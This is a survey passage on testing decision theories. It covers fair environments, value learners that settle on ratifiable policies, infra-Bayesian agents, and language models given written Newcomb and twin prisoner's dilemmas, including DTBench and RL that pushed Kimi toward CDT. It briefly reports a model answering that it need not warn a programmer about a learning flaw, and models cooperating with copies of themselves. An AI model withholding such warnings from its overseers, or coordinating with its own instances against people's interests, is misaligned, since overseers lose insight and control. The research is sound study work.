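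EDT can't rest its case on winnings either. As Greene notes, in transparent Newcomb both CDT and EDT agents tend to end up poor.

### Which environments are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that dilemma. In a test environment, payoffs may therefore depend on what an agent decides, or would decide, but not on how its code is written. Greene calls nearly the same condition *theory-extensionality*. He argues that a demon killing everyone who follows CDT would no more count against CDT than someone poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment would count against the treatment.

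The 5-and-10 world meets the condition. Botworld's precommitment game and Troll Bridge don't, because their outcomes depend on the agent's code as well as its choices. Such environments can still help in studying how an agent reasons, but a low score in one is weak evidence against the agent's decision theory.

The phrase "in that dilemma" leaves the designer to decide what counts as one dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair for a mind reader to pay $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. In Tempting Button, the reward in an empty room depends on what the agent would do in a room with a button. That is fair if all the rooms belong to one dilemma, but not if each room is a separate one.

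They also admit they don't know how to define fairness formally. Suppose a designer keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Payoffs depend only on actions, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win. Intuitively, the designer should test each agent against a copy of itself. This is easy if the environment takes the agent as an input, as an extended environment does, instead of containing a fixed opponent. But nobody has a general method for converting a dilemma that is unfair to one theory into the matching dilemma for another.

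Accurate beliefs matter just as much, since an agent that doesn't suspect a predictor may take both boxes under any of the theories. Greene also ignores limits on thinking time when he compares theories in the ideal case. In non-ideal cases he would give every theory the same limited time and abilities, and any test of real programs has to be a non-ideal comparison of this kind.

### Giving everyone the same theory

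In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining "better". He takes the position of a policy-maker who could influence how people decide, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give the highest average utility if everyone followed it. He writes this average as E(U(*d*)), the expected utility if an intervention set the whole population's decision theory to *d*.

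In his version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds a small sum *x* and the opaque box holds a large sum *z* or nothing. A population that follows theory *d* then averages

*x* × P(two-boxing) + *z* × (1 − P(prediction of two-boxing)).

CDT agents always two-box, and EDT agents always one-box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the whole population switches from EDT to CDT. Each person gains *x* from this switch and loses *z*Δ on average, so CDT does better if Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 for the usual *x* = $1,000 and *z* = $1,000,000.

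If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices and stays that accurate after the intervention, Δ is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives the familiar threshold of 50.05 percent. But the intervention may make the predictor less accurate. Suppose the predictor uses age, sex and education, which happen to correlate with people's decision theories. Its record can be excellent, but teaching everyone EDT doesn't change these traits, so the predictions stay the same, Δ is zero, and CDT wins by exactly *x*. A designer can check for this by installing several decision theories in otherwise identical agents and seeing whether the predictions change.

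Sjölander proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises its own utility instead of the population average. He proves that no theory does better on his measure if the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and a decision theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because the theory also affects the prediction. Personal decision theory two-boxes there and does no better than CDT. For this comparison, Sjölander assumes something close to fairness, namely that theories leading everyone to the same act also lead to the same predictions.

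He leaves interactions between agents for future work, and these can make his measure and a contest between individuals give different results. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* mentions a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament with one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow logical decision theories, the family to which FDT belongs. Suppose that everyone plays everyone else once, nobody can tell whom they face, and the 99 cooperate. With the twin game's payoffs (2 for a lone defector, −1 for its partner), the CDT agent finishes first, averaging 2 a game while the others average about 0.98. But everyone would average 0 in a tournament of 100 CDT agents and 1 in a tournament of 100 cooperators. Arbital describes the case as an arguable counterexample to the claim that logical decision theories do better than CDT. Whether it is one depends on whether the designer wants to compare agents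 within the mixed tournament or compare the two uniform tournaments.

### Where value learners can settle

The agents discussed so far start with a decision theory and a full description of their situation. A reinforcement learner starts with neither and learns only from the rewards it receives. Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of each action's reward, such as a running average, and choose actions based on those estimates.

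In the Newcomb bandit, such a learner drifts towards two-boxing, because its average payoff always looks 5 higher than that of one-boxing. The learner correctly measures both averages under its current policy, but its shift towards two-boxing lowers them. When it one-boxes nine times in ten, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14, but these fall to 0 and 5 when it always two-boxes.

Bell and colleagues generalise this with a notion from philosophy. A policy is *ratifiable* (in their terms, strongly ratifiable) if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Their theorem covers any value learner that in the long run takes only actions with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If such a learner's policy does converge, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the learner keeps visiting.

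Suppose the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action. Its estimates would become accurate, so the learner would eventually rank that action below another and stop taking it. This contradicts the assumption that the policy had settled. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the condition on estimates in any continuous environment, provided that they try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates.

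The table compares the best policies with the ratifiable ones. In the coordination game, an agent and a twin that samples from the same policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently.

| Environment | Best policy and its value | Ratifiable policies and their values |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb bandit | Always one-box: 10 | Always two-box: 5 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, separate draws | Always cooperate: 1 | Always defect: 0 |
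| Coordination game | Always *a*: 2 | Always *a*: 2; always *b*: 1; *a* one time in three: 0.67 |
| Death in Damascus | Even mixing: 5 | Even mixing: 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo two times in three: 6.67 | Aleppo two times in three: 6.67 |

In the Newcomb bandit, a learner of this type can therefore settle only on two-boxing. Pushing a visible button is the only ratifiable response in Tempting Button, which fits what Q-learning did there. The coordination game has three ratifiable policies, and one of them, choosing *a* one time in three, earns less than any other policy. In a symmetric game against a twin with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, so these results match what game theorists would expect.

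The learner in the Newcomb bandit fails by the standard of policy value, because it earns only half of what it could, but by the other standard each of its choices is the best available. Philosophers still argue about whether rational decisions have to be ratifiable, so the theorem doesn't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. But a designer can use it to predict which side's recommendation a value learner will end up following, however good the encoding.

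### If the learner stops exploring

The theorem requires accurate estimates even for actions the learner has stopped taking. Without continued exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only the weaker result that all actions the final policy still takes must have the same expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as always one-boxing, trivially meets this condition.

A learner that never explores and happens to start with a higher estimate for one-boxing will take one box, receive 10, and keep one-boxing forever. It gets the maximum reward only because it never finds out what two-boxing would give. A designer who saw only its rewards would think it had chosen wisely.

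Bell and colleagues also construct an environment whose best policy fails even the weaker test. One action always pays exactly 1 more than the other, but both payoffs fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even split:

reward of the better action = 1 − 100(*p* − ½)², reward of the other = −100(*p* − ½)²,

where *p* is the probability of the better action. The best policy has *p* = 0.505 and earns about 0.50 a round. Since one action always pays more, a learner that keeps exploring moves towards always taking it. At *p* = 1 it earns −24.

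### Learning to mix in Death in Damascus

The best policy in Death in Damascus is ratifiable, so the theorem doesn't rule out a learner reaching it, but the learner's way of choosing actions can prevent it. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. It therefore always favors one action, while the only ratifiable policy is to choose both actions with equal probability. As a result, an epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades but never stops can't converge at all.

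Instead, the learner keeps switching between the cities. While it mostly stays in Damascus, Death is mostly there too, so the learner's rare trips to Aleppo pay about 10. Aleppo's average payoff overtakes that of Damascus, the learner switches, and Death's predictions switch with it. By symmetry, the learner spends about half of its rounds favouring each city. The environment responds to the current policy, which strongly favours one city in every round, but a designer who counted actions over the whole run would see an even split and might mistake it for the best policy. With ε fixed at 5 percent, the learner averages 0.95, against 5 for tossing a coin.

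Bell and colleagues prove that action frequencies can converge even when policies don't, but only under certain conditions. If a learner's exploration fades, two actions can both keep a lasting share of the rounds only if always taking one yields the same reward as always taking the other. In the symmetric version, always staying and always fleeing both yield 0, so an even split is possible. In the asymmetric version, where meeting Death in Aleppo still yields 5, always staying yields 0 and always fleeing yields 5. If the frequencies converge in this version, the learner goes to Aleppo in nearly every round and averages about 5, below the possible 6.67.

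A *softmax* learner can mix actions in any proportion. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the action's estimated value and *T* is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls it increasingly favours the action with the higher estimate. It takes one action twice as often as another when the first action's estimate is higher by *T* × ln 2, or about 0.69*T*.

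Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on asymmetric Death in Damascus. They set the temperature after *n* rounds to *n*^(−*c*) and varied the cooling rate *c*. A run counted as a success if the learner's estimated reward for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. This threshold separates the best policy, under which both cities yield 6.67, from always going to Aleppo, which yields 5. They did 20,000 runs at each cooling rate, in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 at each rate between 0.5 and 0.55, in steps of 0.005.

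The learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy if its temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues used the large batch of runs to examine a kink in the success curve at *c* = 0.5 and found that it was real. One possible explanation is that the random error in an average of *n* rewards shrinks as *n*^(−0.5), so a learner whose temperature falls faster than that ends up reacting to differences smaller than its own error. At *c* = 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 rounds is about 0.08, so the estimates for the two cities have to differ by only about 0.05 to hold the two-to-one mixture.

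If a designer runs only one softmax learner and it fails, the failure may therefore be due more to the cooling schedule than to the dilemma. Bell and colleagues also found that learners often converged slowly, even though the problems were simple.

### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy, but even a slowly cooling softmax learner doesn't always reach one. Bell and colleagues prove this with an environment called the Repellor Problem. Its three actions are arranged in a circle, and each action's reward includes the probability that the agent takes the next action in the circle. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three with equal probability. Near that policy, each action also gets a bonus that grows with its own probability. As soon as the learner slightly favours one action, the bonus raises that action's reward. The learner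 then favours it more, and its policy almost surely never converges.

A more natural example is Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners don't converge here, and five runs support this. They also ran an epsilon-greedy learner five times with ε at 0.01. It swung from one move to another, and the swings kept getting longer.

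This game also shows why convergence is a poor way to score agents. Against an opponent with the same policy, wins and losses are equally likely, and the agent loses an average of 4.5 per round that isn't a draw. Always playing rock leads only to draws and earns 0, the best possible result. Playing each move with equal probability, the only ratifiable policy, earns an average of −3, the worst possible result. The epsilon-greedy learner never settles, but at any given time it nearly always plays one move, so its expected payoff is about −0.09, far better than if it converged.

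Bell and colleagues expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike. They don't conclude that value learning is useless in Newcomblike environments, and would like to extend existing methods to detect and correct these failures. Their theorem doesn't cover methods that adjust the policy directly, which include two of the four algorithms in the Tempting Button runs.

### An agent that compares whole policies

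The conflict in the Newcomb bandit arises because the learner attaches values to actions. A learner could attach them to policies instead. If it tries three policies for a while each (always two-boxing, tossing a coin, and always one-boxing), it records average payoffs of 5, 7.5 and 10 respectively, and picks one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this type converge to the policy that EDT would rank highest among those they consider. For this to work, the predictor has to respond to the policy the learner is trying out, and the learner has to keep a separate record for each policy.

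Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares policies by calculation. It follows *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents that can't assume the true world is among their hypotheses. A Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It then judges each policy by the worst case in the set.

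Each round has three steps:

1. For every policy on a finite list, the agent calculates the expected reward under each hypothesis in the set and keeps the lowest figure.
2. It picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest and draws an action from it.
3. It updates its hypotheses on what it observes. Each hypothesis carries a running offset that records what the agent would have earned in the possibilities now ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

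If the set contains only one hypothesis, the lowest figure is the expected reward under that hypothesis. In four ordinary two-armed bandits, an agent with a single-hypothesis set behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

The worst-case rule has both a benefit and a drawback in what Aryal and colleagues call a trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally pays −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents below start with a specific one. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

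| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly mistaken Bayesian suffers, but it does no better than a Bayesian with the right expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to a high median regret of 39.6, which corresponds to 99 pulls of the weaker arm at an average loss of 0.4 each.

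In simulations of the $10-and-$1 version of Newcomb's problem, averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy both above and below the 0.55 accuracy threshold. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game, but they give no figures for these.

The agent succeeds where value learners fail because it compares whole policies and accounts for the predictor's response to each. But it didn't learn any of this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Because the environment is fully known, there is only one hypothesis, so the worst-case rule has no effect. Any program that calculated the expected reward of each policy on the list would make the same choices. Aryal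 and colleagues acknowledge that an EDT agent would also one-box with a good predictor, but they argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

Suppose an agent following the worst-case rule knows the payoffs but not the predictor's accuracy. It considers every accuracy from 0.5 to 1 possible and assigns no probabilities to them. Always one-boxing earns $5 in the worst case, when the predictor guesses at random. Always two-boxing earns $1 in the worst case, when the predictor is perfect. Tossing a fair coin earns $5.50 at any accuracy, so the agent tosses a coin. With a perfect predictor, it gives up $4.50 a round compared with always one-boxing. It also can't learn to do better from experience, because a predictor that reads a fifty-fifty policy fills the box half the time, however accurate it is.

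## Dilemmas put to language models in words

A researcher can give a language model Newcomb's problem by typing a paragraph that describes the two boxes and asks for a choice. The model writes out some reasoning and answers "one box" or "both boxes". This takes minutes, but the prompt only describes the dilemma. No program predicts the model's choice or fills a box, and the model receives no payoff for its answer.

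Such a prompt also gives the model the facts that lemonhope wanted an agent to discover, such as what Omega does and how often it predicts correctly. The model only has to choose, but its choice is harder to interpret. A model that answers "one box" may be describing what it would do with real boxes, or it may be treating the prompt as a philosophy exam question.

A designer can make the predictor described in the prompt real by calling the model twice with the same prompt. A program fills the box according to the first answer and works out the winnings from the second. This is the Newcomb bandit with a language model as the agent, and the prompt has to describe the program accurately. It can't give the predictor's accuracy as 99 percent, for example, if the model's answers vary much from call to call. Without a program, the model never sees a result that could show a claim in the prompt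 to be false. The designer also has no winnings to count, so they can score the choice only by deciding in advance which decision theory is right.

### Separating capability from attitude

Oesterheld and colleagues avoided that decision in DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmark results, counts 537 questions in it. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, while 130 test attitude and have none.

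Some capability questions describe a situation and ask what CDT or EDT would recommend. For Newcomb's problem, the correct answer for CDT is to take both boxes, whatever the model thinks of CDT. An attitude question about the same situation asks what the model itself would do. Other attitude questions are more abstract. One mentions a 2013 survey of LessWrong users in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and asks whether, given this, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT.

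The strongest models now answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about eight wrong answers out of 407. Random guessing scores 40 percent. A high score shows that a model can work out what each theory implies, but it doesn't show which theory the model would follow.

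More capable models' answers to the attitude questions tend to agree more with EDT. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), Oesterheld and colleagues first found this trend, and Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

An answer that matches EDT often matches FDT as well. Emery Cooper, who helped create the benchmark, looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. Excluding questions that don't measure attitude cleanly, there were 17. Cooper thinks that EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend the same thing in 13 of them, and that ordinary EDT differs from the other two theories in only two. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether a model prefers EDT or FDT.

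The labels also depend on which version of a theory the grader uses. One of the 13 questions has the structure of the smoking lesion problem. Cooper thinks that EDT recommends the equivalent of smoking there, because an agent that has already noticed its urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of refraining, which is the textbook verdict for EDT.

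In one of the questions Cooper left out, an AI assistant notices that a learning program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The benchmark counts this as a CDT answer, but a model could answer "no" without agreeing with CDT.

### Training a model against its own answers

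The August 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* used written dilemmas to train Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 as well as to test it. The reinforcement learning (RL) used 32 prompts.

In one prompt, two stalls sell the same goods at a one-day fair, and each vendor must either hold the standard price or slash it. The other vendor is "another instance of this model with the same weights". Holding the price counts as cooperating, and the payoffs match those of the twin game above. Some prompts make the choice less obvious. In one, Kimi has to write a haiku, and an automated check tests only whether it mentions a river. Mentioning one counts as cooperating. In half of the prompts, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2.

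At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The program graded each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15. It then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Training continued until the model's behaviour settled, which took 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers.

Suppose that eight of the 16 answers are to cooperate and eight are to defect, and that a lone defector gets 2. Each cooperator faces seven other cooperators and eight defectors, while each defector faces eight cooperators and seven other defectors.

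| | Total against the other 15 | Grade | Difference from the group's mean of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator | 7 × 1 + 8 × (−1) = −1 | −1/15 | −17/30 |
| Each defector | 8 × 2 + 7 × 0 = 16 | 16/15 | +17/30 |

With these payoffs, a defector's grade is 17/15 higher than a cooperator's in any mixed group, so the training makes defecting more likely. For example, if 15 answers cooperate and one defects, the defector gets 2 and each cooperator gets 13/15. If all 16 cooperate, every grade is 1, and if all 16 defect, every grade is 0. In both cases each grade equals the group's mean, so the training reinforces neither choice. The drop from 1 to 0 never counts against defection, because the program compares answers only within a group.

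The prompt's claim about a copy is true here, since the other 15 answers come from the same weights and prompt. But the program draws each answer separately and grades it as if the other 15 were fixed. This is the twin game with a shared policy and separate draws, in which always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues' theorem covers value learners. This method adjusts the policy directly, but it also pushes the model toward always defecting.

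In the 16 prompts with the larger prize, a model that cooperates with probability *p* earns 9*p* − 8*p*² on average, so it does best by cooperating about 56 percent of the time. This earns about 2.53, compared with 1 for always cooperating and 0 for always defecting. The training still favours defection even when the model cooperates much less often than that.

Pairing the answers off, instead of comparing each with all the others, would have given noisier feedback. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, the cooperators might be paired with each other, leaving the defectors as the other pair. The cooperators would then get 1 each and the defectors 0, so that training step would favour cooperation.

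Kimi's reasoning about the two stalls changed during training. In a sample from the first step, it noted that slashing the price pays more whatever the other vendor does. It then argued that two identical instances would make the same choice, so it was in effect choosing for both, and it held its price. It still held the price in a sample from step 35. At step 70, it argued that its choice couldn't influence the other vendor's simultaneous choice, and slashed the price.

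### From defecting to endorsing CDT

Unsurprisingly, the training produced defection. The experiment was meant to test whether it would also change what Kimi said about decision theory in other contexts. Kimi was asked 1,000 times before and after training which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often afterward.

On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The net change was about 32 percent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The comparison appears to rest on one answer per question, so some answers may have changed by chance, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a lopsided split. Of the 24 questions, only three were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts and three were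 abstract. The trained model still got just under 90 percent of the capability questions right, so it could still tell the theories apart.

The change varied by question. On the question about the LessWrong survey, Kimi chose CDT in 11.8 percent of answers before training and 25.4 percent afterwards, so it still usually chose EDT. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. The mention of LessWrong seems to have led Kimi to reason towards the forum's usual view that cooperation is rational.

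*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* presents these results only as a demonstration that the effect is possible. The environment was very simple, and several design choices made the effect easy to observe. AI companies are unlikely to train their models directly on twin dilemmas. They may train many instances of a model together in more general settings, possibly for much longer, but the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier in those settings. Later training might also override the effect. Nobody has a good estimate of its size in commercial models.

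The post also considers preventing the effect by training the model to choose the policy that would work best if every instance in its position followed it, and then to carry out that policy. With the original payoffs, the model would always cooperate, so there would be no defecting answers for the training to reinforce. But if a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 2, the best policy is a mixed one, and a language model may not be able to randomise reliably in its own reasoning. Its answers would vary anyway, and the training would keep reinforcing the ones that defect. The post suggests giving the model a random number generator so that it can follow the mixed policy on purpose.

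### Telling a model how similar the other player is

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. In the first experiment, the score was just a number in the prompt and didn't measure anything. They collected ten answers from each model at each score.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
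|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, becoming complete somewhere between 60 and 80 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 percent when the score is 80 percent, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions throughout, and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

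When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Merely mentioning a similarity score apparently affected three models (Gemini, Grok and Qwen), which sometimes cooperated when the prompt described the score as unavailable.

The model has to interpret a score such as 70 percent, because the score doesn't determine what the other player will do. Many models read it as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, usually assuming that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs of the twin game, and *b* for the score, cooperating is then worth *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better if the score is above 50 percent. In a few answers, the model instead assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, which gives the 75 percent threshold of the imperfect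 twin. Since the scores went up in steps of 10, a model would start cooperating at 60 percent under the first reading and at 80 percent under the second. This matches the range in which the six models reached full cooperation, though it doesn't prove that they all reasoned this way.

Kundu and colleagues turn the first reading into a formal model. Suppose both players follow the same policy, and one considers switching to a different one. The other player makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keeps the original policy. The shared policy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise the first player's expected payoff. This is an ordinary symmetric Nash equilibrium when *b* = 0, and the best policy for both players to share when *b* = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating is the only equilibrium of this kind when *b* is above one half.

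Another language model classified the reasons that models gave. Models often cited their own payoff as an important reason, whatever the score, but rarely the players' total payoff. As the score rose, more of the reasoning appealed to *superrationality*, the idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, which appeared in up to 96 percent of answers. This suggests that the models cooperated largely because they expected to gain from it. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, so it defected even when the score was 100 percent.

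### When the claim of similarity is empty

Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score supposedly came from. They attributed it in some prompts to how often the two players agreed on tests of moral judgement, knowledge or decision theory, and in others to random coin tosses or die rolls, which provide no evidence about how anyone will play.

The source of the scores made little difference. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Gemini and Claude also cooperated in response to the random scores. Unlike in the first experiment, Claude cooperated at high rates when the score was 60 percent or higher.

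In a further test, Kundu and colleagues based the similarity scores on the models' actual answers to 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. They either applied a fixed formula, usually the rate at which two models gave the same answer, or asked one model to judge how similar the other was to itself. The judging model saw the other's answers and explanations but not its own. The two models then played the prisoner's dilemma with the resulting score as their only information about each other.

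The method of measuring similarity mattered most for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. The models' answers often differed, so the formula gave low similarity scores, and the models then nearly always defected. Their average payoff was 1.02, on a scale where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the models judged similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and their average payoff was 1.62. The models and the game were the same, so the extra cooperation came from the change in method. To learn whether a model responds to a real link with another player, a designer therefore has to include prompts in which the claimed link is false or irrelevant.

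### What makes "another instance of you" true

Kundu and colleagues count two language-model agents as exact copies only if they have the same base model, the same *quantisation* (the numerical precision of the model's stored weights), the same surrounding software and the same prompt. Even exact copies may choose differently, because a language model normally picks each word or part of a word at random, weighted by probability. The copies have the same overall probability of cooperating, but one may write reasoning that ends in cooperation while the other defects.

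Kimi sometimes missed that two instances can give different answers. In the first-step sample about the two stalls, it assumed that the instances were deterministic and would therefore give the same answer, although the training compared separately sampled answers. Some of the 32 prompts state that the other instance's choice may differ.

When one call's answer counts for both players, they always make the same choice. Separate calls with the same prompt give both players the same probability of cooperating, but their choices can differ. With separate calls, what EDT recommends depends on what the model believes about its own probability of cooperating. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* works through several cases, presented here with the payoffs of the twin game. In each case, the model considers cooperation and defection equally likely before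 it chooses.

| Belief about its own rate of cooperation | Twin cooperates, if the model does | Twin cooperates, if the model defects | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 100 percent | 100% | 0% | Cooperating |
| Any rate, with extreme rates likelier (a Beta(½, ½) distribution) | 75% | 25% | Either |
| Any rate, all equally likely | 67% | 33% | Defecting |
| Exactly 50 percent | 50% | 50% | Defecting |

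The recommendations follow from the threshold for imperfect twins, which is a difference of 50 percentage points between the two middle columns. In the prompts with a prize of 10 for a lone defector, the threshold is about 83 points. A model that has measured its own behaviour over many runs is close to the last row, so it should defect under EDT as well as CDT. The experiment's prompts don't include Kimi's rate of cooperation, and a model may not be able to work it out by introspection. The post compares this to asking people how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that defects against its copy is following CDT.

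### Whether models recognise the puzzles

A model that has read about Newcomb's problem might repeat a familiar answer without working through the case. Changing the story doesn't prevent this. None of the 32 training prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the set-up. In its first-step reasoning about the two stalls, Kimi identified the prisoner's dilemma at once, compared it to Newcomb's problem, and noted that many prompts of this type are meant to elicit cooperation with a copy. In an earlier training run, Kimi responded to the question about the LessWrong survey by trying to recall the survey's figures and guessing which benchmark the question came from.

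*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test, found that the major models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. It suggests that the models may have learned this as the right answer from their training data, since people who write about decision theory online may favour it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suspects that models name the theory the user seems to favour, because people who bring up a niche theory are usually fans of it. Nobody has tested this explanation against the alternative that the models choose FDT because of the arguments for it.

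The questions in DTBench are mostly original, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers, but it may still have read the standard arguments. A designer can get some evidence of whether a model is relying on them by changing the numbers so that the famous answer is wrong. Suppose the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box may hold $10, and the predictor is right 52 percent of the time. One-boxing is worth $5.20 and two-boxing $5.80, even if the agent treats its choice as evidence of what was predicted. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend two-boxing, so a model that takes one box may well be repeating an answer it has read. Kundu and colleagues found that the cooperation of language models changed fairly predictably with the payoffs, and that it fitted their formal model more closely when the language models reasoned for longer. This suggests that the language models were doing at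 least some of the calculation themselves.
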